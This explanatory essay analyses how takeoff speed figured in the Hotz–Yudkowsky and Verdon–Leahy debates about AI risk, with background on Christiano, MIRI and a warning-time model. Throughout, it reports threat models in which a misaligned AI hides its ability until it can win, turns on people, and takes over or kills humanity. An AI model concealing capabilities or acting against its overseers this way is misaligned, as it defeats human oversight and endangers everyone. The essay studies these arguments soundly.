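# Takeoff speed in the Hotz–Yudkowsky and Verdon–Leahy debates

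## What does "foom" mean, and who debated it?

"Foom" is slang for recursive self-improvement so rapid that an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps make the next. The end point is superintelligence, which is AI far better than any human or human organisation at nearly all intellectual tasks.

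Two public debates considered, among other things, whether AI could improve itself so fast that nobody would have time to respond. In August 2023 George Hotz, an American hacker and entrepreneur, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades. In February 2024 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist known online as Beff Jezos, debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. Yudkowsky and Leahy think AI on its present course will probably end in disaster for humanity. Hotz and Verdon worry more about a few people or governments controlling it.

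### Speed and date

Self-improvement need not be quick. A company whose AI writes part of the code for its next AI already has a weak form of the loop, but each cycle may still take a year because people have to build data centres, run experiments and wait for results. Foom requires the cycles to get faster, or to produce larger gains each time, until AI makes more progress in a few weeks than in the preceding decades.

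Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A timeline is how long it will be until AI of a given ability exists. A person can believe that takeoff will be slow without believing that it is a long way off, and vice versa. Suppose superintelligence arrives either in 2060 after a one-week takeoff or in 2035 after a ten-year takeoff. The second scenario has a much shorter timeline but a much slower takeoff, which would begin two years after Hotz and Yudkowsky debated in 2023. The fast takeoff would begin almost thirty-seven years after the debate.

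Writers measure takeoff between different start and end points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains. In the summary by AI Impacts, he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures from AI that can do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and gives about a 50 per cent chance that this takes under three years. The chance falls to about 30 per cent if takeoff is measured by the share of AI research that AI can do, even though the forecaster expects the same events. Speed also differs from smoothness, since AI could pass through every intermediate level of ability without a jump and still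 complete takeoff in a month.

Takeoff speed matters mainly because it affects warning time, the time between clear signs of danger and the point at which people can no longer respond. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the two cases. In a slow takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes deadly. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments can act, though no single actor controls the result. In a fast takeoff, researchers must finish the work of alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend) beforehand, without trial and error, but whoever builds the first system controls the result and does not need to lobby anyone.

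A crux is a disputed claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The same claim can be a crux for one person and not for another. Takeoff speed is a crux for someone who feels safe about AI only because they expect it to advance over decades, since they would start to worry if convinced that a week was more likely. Someone who expects disaster at either speed may argue sincerely about takeoff, but changing their mind about it wouldn't change their conclusion.

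### The dispute before the debates

Yudkowsky had been arguing about this since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog read by thousands. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built humanlike AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks less plausible.

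Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later took over the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, which would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

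World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of growth far faster than the world economy has ever known, before growth became faster still. The word "complete" is essential because four years that contain a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling as well, so almost any takeoff would pass the test if the four years didn't have to finish first.

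A takeoff that is slow in this sense can still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a toy model in which total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI and human output are equal, at one unit each, because the total then rises from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1 per cent of human output. The total roughly doubles over those four years, and slightly more than doubles once ordinary growth in human output is included. The takeoff therefore barely qualifies as slow under Christiano's test, although AI goes from about 1 per cent to three quarters of the world economy in five years. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the total rises by only a half to two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast.

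On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano met on a Discord server to debate takeoff speed. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* labels Christiano's view "soft takeoff" and Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", with "FOOM" as the classic name for the phase change that Yudkowsky expected. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky first comments on Christiano's essay passage by passage. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of economic output would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the one-year doubling. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until everybody fell over dead.

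He argued that AI ability could rise steadily without any unusual change in economic output, either because regulators kept a useful AI out of the economy for years or because an AI that meant to act against people hid its ability until it could win. He also doubted that small gains in technology have small effects. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 per cent of the human impact on the world.

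Christiano answered the chimpanzee analogy by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, which left a large, easy gain available. AI companies look for exactly such gains, he argued, and will make them one by one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* also gives the analogy little weight, which seems right. But Christiano's answer doesn't address the points about regulators and concealment, which are enough to make world output a doubtful warning sign even if AI ability grows smoothly.

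Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about recursive self-improvement than their labels suggest. Christiano agreed that AI which develops better AI will lead to runaway growth, but he expected mediocre self-improvers to come before great ones, so that the runaway would begin gradually. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts this view with a thought experiment from an earlier paper of Yudkowsky's. Computing hardware used to double in power about every eighteen months with human engineers doing the work, and Yudkowsky asked whether minds that ran a million times faster would still need that long. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives about 47 seconds. Factories and physical experiments would not speed up by the same factor, so the true figure lies somewhere between 47 seconds and eighteen months, and much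 of the disagreement about foom is over where.

### The four men

Hotz became famous at seventeen, when he unlocked the iPhone so it would work on other phone networks. He later broke the security of the PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him. He then founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, and by 2023 he was running a start-up that builds software and computers for neural networks.

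Hotz is more safely described as someone who doubted foom and wanted many people to have AI than as an accelerationist like Verdon. His views on AI supply are not enough to support that label. He also debated Leahy in 2023, and he did not call himself an accelerationist in his opening statement there. He agreed that intelligence is very dangerous, and said that political decisions might slow the growth of AI or speed it up, but that the direction was settled. He feared a world in which one person or a small group has a superintelligence and he does not.

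Yudkowsky co-founded the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and later started the forum LessWrong, which has hosted much of the argument about takeoff. His public statements about self-improvement changed over those years. By 2023 he was calling for a halt to AI development, and he defended that position to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who later moderated his debate with Hotz. *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast* covers that interview, in which Patel spent four hours proposing reasons AI might not kill everyone and Yudkowsky argued that each one failed.

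Verdon is a theoretical physicist. He led work on quantum deep learning at Google's experimental lab, Google X, and then founded the computing start-up Extropic, according to Lonsdale in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. As Beff Jezos, he co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that favours developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the May 2022 tweet in which he introduced it. In diyhpl.us' transcript *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), one of the people who started the movement says that perhaps twenty people were riffing at three or four in the morning and put a joke label on beliefs they already shared. The speaker said they were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so they just put out the principles.

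In March 2023, Verdon, still anonymous, debated AI safety on the Moment of Zen podcast, in *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). That September, he and other e/acc figures debated a critic who thinks doom is extremely likely, in an audio session on X. The critic's show, Doom Debates, has republished the session as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025). Journalists revealed Verdon's name late in 2023, and *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* is introduced as his first video appearance with his face showing. He debated Leahy a couple of months later.

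Leahy came to AI safety from open source. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and released large language models for anyone to use, and then became chief executive of Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment. In June 2023, before either debate, he was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The topics included why the danger might come early and whether people could simply switch off an out-of-control AI.

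### The two events

Hotz and Yudkowsky debated for about 90 minutes on 15 August 2023, live on Twitter and YouTube. Patel told the audience at the start of Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) that he would mostly stay out of the way, and he asked only a few follow-up questions. Hotz steered the debate by raising one objection after another, usually moving on after Yudkowsky answered.

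Machine Learning Street Talk released the Verdon–Leahy debate on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). In the podcast's chapter list, the debate starts at 3:35 and the concluding reflections at 2:41:46. On YouTube, they start at 8:44 and 2:46:55. In both versions, the debate runs for two hours and 38 minutes before the closing remarks. To match the video, add five minutes and nine seconds to a podcast timestamp.

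The moderator also stayed almost entirely out of this debate, according to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a long commentary whose writer was much closer to Leahy's side. Leahy asked most of the questions, and the discussion was mainly about Verdon's beliefs, especially in the first two hours. The commentary treats this as fair because Leahy's views were already well known. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, written by a viewer, is less charitable. It describes Leahy's strategy as getting Verdon to state an ultimate goal and then picking apart the wording. Verdon complained afterwards of grandstanding.

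In August Hotz, who doubted the danger, questioned Yudkowsky, who feared it. In February the questioner was Leahy, who shared Yudkowsky's fear. How often takeoff speed came up depended partly on what the questioner wanted to discuss, so if Leahy said little about it, that may only be because nobody pressed him.

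## What did Hotz and Yudkowsky say about rapid self-improvement?

Hotz came to argue against foom, and Yudkowsky mostly declined to defend it. Hotz took this as agreement that there would be no foom and repeatedly said so, but Yudkowsky told him more than once that they did not agree.

The timestamps below come from *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate*, notes posted by a listener who mostly sided with Yudkowsky. Except for the words in quotation marks, the statements attributed to the two men are that listener's paraphrases.

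### The server farm

Hotz opened at 4:00 by conceding that recursive self-improvement is possible and accepting the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he denied that intelligence could go critical on a server farm and then kill everyone with diamond nanobots, hypothetical molecular machines that Yudkowsky often cites as something a superintelligence might build. Hotz called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

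The nuclear metaphor helps to explain how Hotz could accept self-improvement and still reject foom. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes fewer than one more to split on average, and runs away if each causes more than one. If each improvement to an AI makes possible another half as large, the improvements never stop, but together they add up to only twice the first. If each is instead 10 per cent larger than the one before, the fiftieth is over a hundred times as large as the first. Hotz accepted that a self-improvement loop exists but doubted that it would run away, at least while the AI has only the computers in the building to work with.

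Hotz (2023) gave part of his reason in a blog post, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wrote that search and optimisation "are not magic, they are just hard", and that a superintelligence won't be able to crack AES, a standard form of encryption. He thought people should expect many other searches to stay very hard for it too, including the search for a nanobot design that works first time.

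Yudkowsky replied at 5:00 that his argument didn't need that rate of advance, only a large enough capability gap between AI and people, however long it took to open. He asked Hotz how large a gap, in ability and in speed of thought, would be fatal. In this exchange, Yudkowsky neither offered the evidence Hotz had asked for nor withdrew the claim about rapid self-improvement.

The notes contain no direct answer from Hotz. Within two minutes, by 6:00, he had changed the question from how fast AI would improve to when it would arrive. Yudkowsky answered the new question without pointing out the change. He said that the timing and order of new abilities are much harder to predict than the endpoint, though he expected AI of general human ability within their lifetimes.

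At 9:00 they returned to what an AI could work out by thinking alone. Hotz said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from data rather than reasoning from first principles, and that nobody could solve quantum theory that way. Yudkowsky replied that an AI wouldn't have to solve quantum theory, or be anything like a god, to kill people. When AlphaFold came up again at about 1:17:00, he added that it had relied only on past data and had needed no new experiments. AlphaFold's dependence on decades of laboratory work supports Hotz. But it then predicted structures that no laboratory had measured, which supports Yudkowsky by showing that a system on a server farm can get new knowledge out of old data, though not how much.

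Hotz partly answered Yudkowsky's question about the gap at 15:08, in an exchange about aliens that a commenter under the notes transcribed. He agreed that if they were talking about intelligences "billions of times smarter than humanity", then "we're in trouble". So he accepted that some gap would be fatal, but his answer doesn't show whether he thought the same of an AI ten or a thousand times smarter, and Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have asked.

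### Dates and doubling times

At 11:00 Hotz returned to timing. Yudkowsky asked why it mattered, and Hotz said that it tells you when to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky answered that people won't know exactly when dangerous AI is about to arrive. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's commentary, agrees with Hotz that timelines matter but says he never engaged with this reply. It also says Hotz argued that because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, it must be many decades off. If he did argue that, he was mistaken, because not knowing the date makes both an early and a late arrival harder to rule out.

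Yudkowsky didn't need to know when superintelligence would arrive, partly because he wanted an immediate halt. At 16:00 he confirmed that he would ask for international control over AI chips, and both men agreed that a body with that power sounded terrifying. Hotz's approach was to let AI grow and shut it down at the right moment, which requires a forecast, or at least a reliable warning.

During the same exchange at 11:00, they also agreed that AI progress wouldn't be strictly hyperbolic, though Yudkowsky added that it might effectively be close. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings happen within two years. No physical process can do that, so Yudkowsky conceded very little by agreeing that AI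 wouldn't.

Ordinary exponential growth can be fast enough for foom. A quantity that doubles every day grows about a billionfold in 30 days. Hotz and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about speed on this point, which may be one reason Hotz later thought Yudkowsky had dropped foom.

At 14:00 Hotz put his question more clearly. He said the economy keeps growing and that this is mostly great, then asked how fast is too fast. This was a good question about speed. Yudkowsky asked what the growth was for, and said that runaway growth in weapons, viruses and computer chips would be bad, while growth in most other things would be great. That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't answer Hotz, who wanted to know at what rate people lose the ability to react.

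In the blog post the next day, Hotz wrote that an economy that doubled every day would be scary, while one that doubled every two years "sounds awesome". These doubling times differ by a factor of about 730, and much of the argument about takeoff concerns speeds between them. An economy that doubled every month, for example, would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, and Hotz didn't indicate in the post whether he would find that scary or awesome.

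### Did they agree that there would be no foom?

At 34:00, Hotz asked about AIs that rewrite their own source code, which is the classic form of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky said he no longer talks about it because people find it hard to believe and his argument doesn't depend on it.

Neither of those reasons implies that Yudkowsky had stopped believing it. He treated nanobots the same way at 1:02:30, when Hotz pressed him for the details of how everyone would die. He was willing to leave them out because he didn't need them and might lose some of the audience, but he added that a real superintelligence would of course use them. In this debate he tended to set aside claims that he thought were true but hard to convince people of. That's a reasonable way to talk to a sceptical audience, but it made him easy to misread, especially for an opponent who had come to attack one of those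 claims.

The misreading became clear at about 40:00. While the two were comparing human minds with language models, Hotz returned to timing and tried to establish that they agreed there would be no foom. Yudkowsky said he wasn't agreeing to that, only saying that foom wasn't a crux, because AI could still end in disaster without it.

Hotz replied at 43:00 that time matters because it lets people solve the problem. Yudkowsky asked which problem, and Hotz said alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said that it wouldn't go that slowly, and that he had seen the people working on alignment and they weren't going to solve it. He cared so little about an extra decade because he thought the researchers couldn't use it. But "not that slowly" suggests that some pace would have been slow enough even for him, and the notes contain no figure for it.

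Hotz then said that politicians would ask about timing before acting, and that they would be right to, because superintelligence in one year, ten years and a thousand years are very different cases. By this point he had moved from foom to timelines.

At 44:15 Hotz predicted that there would be no superintelligence within ten years, or by August 2033. Yudkowsky asked how he knew. Hotz agreed that prediction is hard but pointed to his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars within ten years. The note-taker thought this prediction was already at least technically false, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco by the time of the debate. Even if Hotz had been right about cars, that would be weak evidence about superintelligence and no evidence about how quickly an AI could improve itself.

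Hotz then said that AI might surpass humans at every task within ten years, though he wouldn't be surprised if it took fifty, and that this didn't mean doom. A second listener's summary, *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, gives the range as 15 to 50 years. Fifteen fits better with his denial of superintelligence within ten years, but ten doesn't strictly contradict it, because an AI slightly better than people at everything isn't yet far better than every human organisation.

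Hotz also confirmed that "every task" included designing AI and manipulating people. This was his largest concession on foom in the debate, because an AI that designs AI better than people do is the part of the self-improvement loop that sceptics most often doubt will arrive soon. The argument should then have moved to whatever else could hold the loop back, such as the supply of chips and the time that experiments take. Hotz had arguments of that kind. The second listener's list of his main points includes the cost of computing, the need for new scientific data and the difficulty of building robots that copy themselves. But Yudkowsky had been pressing him about the date, and the notes don't show either man returning to the concession.

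Hotz next asked, at 46:00, when the "sharp left turn" would come, meaning the point at which AIs turn on people. Yudkowsky gave a condition instead of a date, saying it would come when the AIs calculated that they could succeed. This was close to the point about concealment that he had made to Christiano in 2021. It means that an attack could come suddenly even after years of slow progress, a kind of suddenness that has little to do with foom.

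Soon afterwards, at about 50:00, when the subject was whether AIs could cooperate with one another, Yudkowsky said that by default he expected AI of the language-model type to scale far enough to rewrite itself, though he was uncertain. At 52:00 he considered AIs that would be too weak to rewrite their own code but would still want to solve the alignment problem for themselves, and thought that case unlikely. Sixteen minutes earlier he had said that he no longer talks about self-rewriting AI, but he plainly still believed in it. In an earlier written discussion, he had also predicted that AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly be enough for foom, but he was less sure about anything weaker.

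### How long would a thousand years take?

At 46:50, Hotz argued that a superintelligence would have easier targets than him. He said it would take the other planets and build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, before it came for people. At 1:18:45, the moderator, Patel, asked why it wouldn't kill Hotz afterwards. Hotz said this would all be slow and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky replied that exponentials don't work like that.

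According to *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, Hotz estimated that it would take about 1,000 years for AIs to use up the rest of the solar system and want the atoms in human beings. The listener tried to check this by comparing the material people now use, put at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, with the combined mass of the Moon, Mars, Mercury, the moons of Jupiter and the asteroid belt, put at 1.44 × 10²⁴ kilograms. The combined mass is about 1.3 billion times larger, or a little over 30 doublings. Assuming that robots double their equipment every five years, the listener mistakenly got 649 years, when 30 doublings would take about 150.

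To make the process last 1,000 years, each doubling would have to take about 33 years, which is slower than the world economy grows today. At the two-year doubling that Hotz called awesome the next day, the process would take about 60 years. If the robots began with a millionth of the material that people use now, they would need 20 more doublings, which would add only 40 years at the two-year rate. Hotz's two reassurances therefore conflict, because if growth is as fast as he hoped, many people alive now would live to see the problem he was leaving to future generations.

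Physical limits could greatly increase these figures. A commenter under the same summary pointed out that machines dismantling planets would have trouble shedding waste heat, so growth couldn't stay exponential. The commenter didn't find this comforting, because the heat limit would give the machines a reason to start on Earth soon after starting on Mars.

Hotz also answered that self-replication is a pipe dream. Yudkowsky said bacteria do it. Hotz asked whether the AIs were going to use biology instead of silicon, and Yudkowsky said they obviously wouldn't use silicon. Hotz called that crazy and said it wasn't the standard foom story. Yudkowsky answered that once an AI had foomed, of course it wouldn't stick with silicon.

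By this point they had confused self-replication, in which a machine makes more machines like itself, with self-improvement, in which an AI makes a better one. Bacteria prove that tiny self-copying machines can exist, and some double in under half an hour. But Hotz had doubted from the start that an AI could quickly design new ones, and bacteria don't prove that it could. Still, Yudkowsky had now described what an AI would do after foom, while Hotz kept asserting in the same part of the debate that they agreed foom wouldn't happen.

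### "Not a crux"

In his closing remarks, at 1:29:00, Hotz said that he had planned to argue against a foom in under ten years, and that they had dismissed it. By the note-taker's count, this was roughly the fifth time he had made the claim. Yudkowsky repeated that he still disagreed about foom but didn't think it was a crux.

"A foom in under ten years" can mean a takeoff that lasts less than ten years or one that happens before 2033. The second listener understood Hotz in the second sense, as denying that a superintelligence could exist and gain the hard power to kill humanity within ten years of 2023. On that reading, the position Hotz had come to attack was partly about timelines from the start. It was mostly Hotz who conflated speed with date. Yudkowsky didn't object, and often answered questions about speed by saying that dates are hard to predict.

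The host of Doom Debates says in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that when he debates, he tries only to get the other person to agree on what the crux is. Hotz and Yudkowsky never reached that agreement about foom. It was a crux only for Hotz, who was calm about AI largely because he expected to have time to respond. When Yudkowsky said that foom wasn't a crux, he meant that his worry about AI didn't depend on it. Hotz seems to have thought Yudkowsky was giving up the claim that foom would happen.

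He wasn't the only one to hear it that way. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* says Yudkowsky wrongly treated foom as a point of agreement. According to the notes, Yudkowsky had insisted on the opposite, so the way he set the subject aside probably misled more than one person. The same viewer complained, fairly, that the two men passed over foom too quickly. Hotz thought he had already won the point and Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter, so neither had much reason to go through the evidence.

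Another viewer, Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, was unsure at first what Hotz was arguing, but settled on the claim that AI's intelligence won't explode quickly, so people will have AIs of their own and time to defend themselves. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that vastly superior AI might take one year, ten or twenty-five, and that it doesn't matter which, because people are unlikely to be ready. As Miessler describes them, Hotz's claim is about how fast AI will improve, while Yudkowsky's is about when it will become vastly superior. Miessler's own reply to Hotz mixes these two questions. He begins with how few years separated the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, which is evidence about speed, and ends by saying that it would be a bad bet to rule out AI far beyond human intelligence "very soon", which is a claim about timing.

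Commenters under the timestamped notes argued over whether Hotz needed Yudkowsky's agreement. One said that the extinction scenario requires an AI with goals, stable goals, rapid self-improvement and the means to kill, so refuting any one of these refutes the scenario. Another replied that rapid self-improvement doesn't belong on the list, since anything with the means to kill everyone is worth worrying about however it got them. The first commenter's logic is sound if the list is right, and it is the best defence of how Hotz argued. But Yudkowsky had rejected that list in his first reply, at 5:00.

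In his blog post the next day, Hotz didn't repeat the claim that he and Yudkowsky had agreed about foom. He said he was "totally" spitballing, but suggested that the crux was whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like inscrutable weight matrices, the huge tables of numbers inside a neural network. He was also glad to have found an empirical disagreement, over whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He didn't name foom as a point of disagreement, but he ended the post by arguing that the rise of thinking machines will be "slow and predictable".

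## Does Yudkowsky's argument need a rapid takeoff?

Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would kill people doesn't need a rapid takeoff. But he also argued that people won't stop or correct AI in time, and speed matters much more to that claim. If takeoff is slow, he needs another reason to think the extra years won't help.

The case he put to Hotz has roughly three premises:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than people.
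2. Those systems will not want what people want.
3. When far more capable systems want a world without people in it, people lose.

None of these is about how quickly AI improves. An AI that took thirty years to overtake people would be just as far ahead of them as one that took a week.

Yudkowsky's closing statement, which a listener transcribed in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, doesn't mention speed either. He described a collection of very smart systems whose desires point in many directions, none of them towards keeping people alive and free. He said that people end up gone however cleverly they play these systems off against each other. He compared such schemes to a perpetual motion machine, to which an inventor can keep adding gears until he can no longer find the flaw, even though the reason it won't work is much simpler than the machine itself.

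MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay that Yudkowsky reviewed, makes the case at greater length. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal. None of these claims is about speed, but in supporting them MIRI says it expects AI of general human ability to lead quickly to superintelligence. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player.

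MIRI also asks readers to picture a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which would give them about two hundred years of thinking every week. An AI could think this fast however long it took to build, so an attack could be over in months even after a thirty-year takeoff.

Recursive self-improvement has a similar supporting role. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger, who both worked at MIRI, said MIRI had talked about it so much mainly because it was a reason to believe that AI would greatly exceed people, at a time when many doubted this. They still thought the argument was sound, but added that the first general AI might work out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before it worked out how to improve itself. A commenter disputed this history, because MIRI had planned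 to build a self-improving AI under its earlier name. Whatever MIRI's original reasons were, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need foom if researchers can make AI far more capable than people by their own efforts.

The premises do have to be true at the same time, though. If researchers solve alignment before AI becomes far more capable than people, the most capable systems will share people's goals and the argument fails. Yudkowsky was therefore also predicting that researchers wouldn't solve alignment in time, while Hotz thought they had enough time.

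### What Hotz wanted the time for

Hotz's reply can be set out in the same way:

1. AI's lead over people will open slowly.
2. While it opens, people can see when AI is becoming dangerous and shut it down.
3. The same years give researchers time to solve alignment.

On shutting AI down, Yudkowsky answered that nobody will know in advance when dangerous AI will arrive. This is a much better answer to someone who expects a fast takeoff. If AI ability doubles every day, people who misjudge the date by a week face a system 128 times as capable as they expected. If it doubles every two years, people who are wrong by a year face one only 1.4 times as capable. Hotz didn't need an exact date, since people could set a limit well below the dangerous level and stop there.

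To set such a limit, people need to know how capable the AI is. Yudkowsky told Hotz that AIs would turn on people when they calculated that they could succeed, and MIRI adds that even fairly unintelligent humans can behave well until a chance comes. Recognising the danger may not be enough either. A cautious company can halt while an incautious one carries on, and the more the economy relies on AI, the more harm switching it off would do. A slow takeoff could make that last problem worse, because businesses would have many more years to become dependent on AI.

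Miessler was more hopeful about warnings. He imagined someone giving an AI agent the goal of killing a political activist. The agent hires a swarm of drones, and bystanders film the activist's death in Trafalgar Square. Dozens more people die in similar attacks within 48 hours, and police and lawmakers worldwide respond almost immediately. Something like this could well happen, and it would help Hotz's case. But the AI in the story is carrying out a murder that a person asked for, and unlike the system Yudkowsky feared, it has no reason to stay hidden until it can defeat everyone.

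Yudkowsky answered the third premise by saying that alignment researchers would fail, a view he had held for some time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a post from April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem "or even try very hard". That is partly a judgement about people, and if hardly anyone uses the time well, having more years won't help much.

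Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible, though the comparison with perpetual motion suggests it is, since no amount of time would help an inventor build a machine that physics forbids. According to the timestamped notes, he told Hotz that a superintelligence could of course solve alignment. In his earlier interview with Patel, he said that it wouldn't be solved in a few years and that he hoped to make people more intelligent first. MIRI says the work could easily take several generations of researchers. So a slow enough takeoff would matter even on Yudkowsky's view, but the delay would have to be far longer than ten years.

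### How long would people have?

A small model helps to separate these claims. Suppose that AI and people start level, that AI's ability then doubles at a fixed interval, and that people's ability stays the same. If people lose control once AI is G times as capable as they are, the time this takes is

T = d × log₂(G)

where d is the doubling time and log₂(G) is the number of doublings needed. A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings. The doubling times that Hotz called scary and awesome, one day and two years, were for the economy. Applied to AI ability, they give about 10 days and about 20 years.

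Suppose that people need five years to respond. Nobody has measured this, so the figure is only illustrative. Their response would come almost five years too late with daily doubling, and about fifteen years early with two-year doubling. It would come just in time if the doubling time were six months.

| Doubling time | Time to a tenfold gap | Time to a thousandfold gap | Time to a millionfold gap |
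|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years | 40 years |

How much warning people would get depends far more on the doubling time than on the size of the fatal gap. If the fatal gap is a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, people get only twice as long, whereas lengthening the doubling time from a day to two years gives them hundreds of times as long. Hotz's question to Yudkowsky about how fast is too fast is therefore more useful for estimating the warning time than Yudkowsky's question to Hotz about how large a gap would be fatal.

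However, the gap in capability that would let AI defeat people could be small. If AI needed to be only six times as capable as people, even doubling every two years would leave about five years. "Six times as capable" also has no agreed unit, and might mean six times as fast, six times as many copies or something harder to count. People might also become more capable by using AI, which would slow the growth of the gap as long as they could trust that AI.

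A late warning can still leave enough time to respond. If AI capability doubles every two years and a thousandfold advantage over humans would be fatal, people who need five years to respond must start before AI is about 180 times as capable as they are. An AI would have to hide a great deal of its ability to pass that point unnoticed.

The five-year assumption is much less certain, because it depends on what people are trying to do. Switching off data centres might take months once governments agreed, but reaching agreement might take decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that very rapid AI progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If MIRI is right that alignment would take several generations, five years is far too short. If several generations means fifty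 years, even a two-year doubling time would leave people thirty years short. To give them enough time, AI ability would have to double no faster than about every five years.

Researchers can work on alignment before takeoff begins, so the time available to them includes the years before AI reaches human level. Hotz therefore has a legitimate reason to care about timelines as well as speed. The extra time helps his argument only to the extent that lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

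The model also assumes a fixed doubling time, which anyone who expects foom will reject. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth that would reach infinity at a definite date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each turn of the self-improvement loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. But it also describes faster-than-exponential growth with no such date.

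Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third eight months and the fourth six months, so that each takes two years divided by its place in the sequence. Capability never becomes infinite, but ten doublings take just under six years, instead of the twenty they would take at two years each. AI is 32 times as capable as people after about four and a half years, and a thousand times as capable some fifteen months later. A takeoff that begins at a pace Hotz would welcome could therefore use up nearly all of the time he was counting on, with most of the change coming near the end.

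### Does gradual progress give people more than one try?

*More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that their case needs a fast takeoff. Collier reports that Yudkowsky denied this in response to an earlier version of the review. She mainly disputes the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. She thinks this claim assumes that today's AIs are too different from the eventual superintelligence to teach researchers anything about it. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will have more than one shot.

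Collier later refined this in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review. She agreed she had been wrong to say the book's argument relied on foom, but said it still needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. That claim is more about how smoothly AI improves than how fast. The reply had argued that the book concerns a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. A weaker AI that tries and fails may teach people something, but it doesn't give them experience with one strong enough to succeed.

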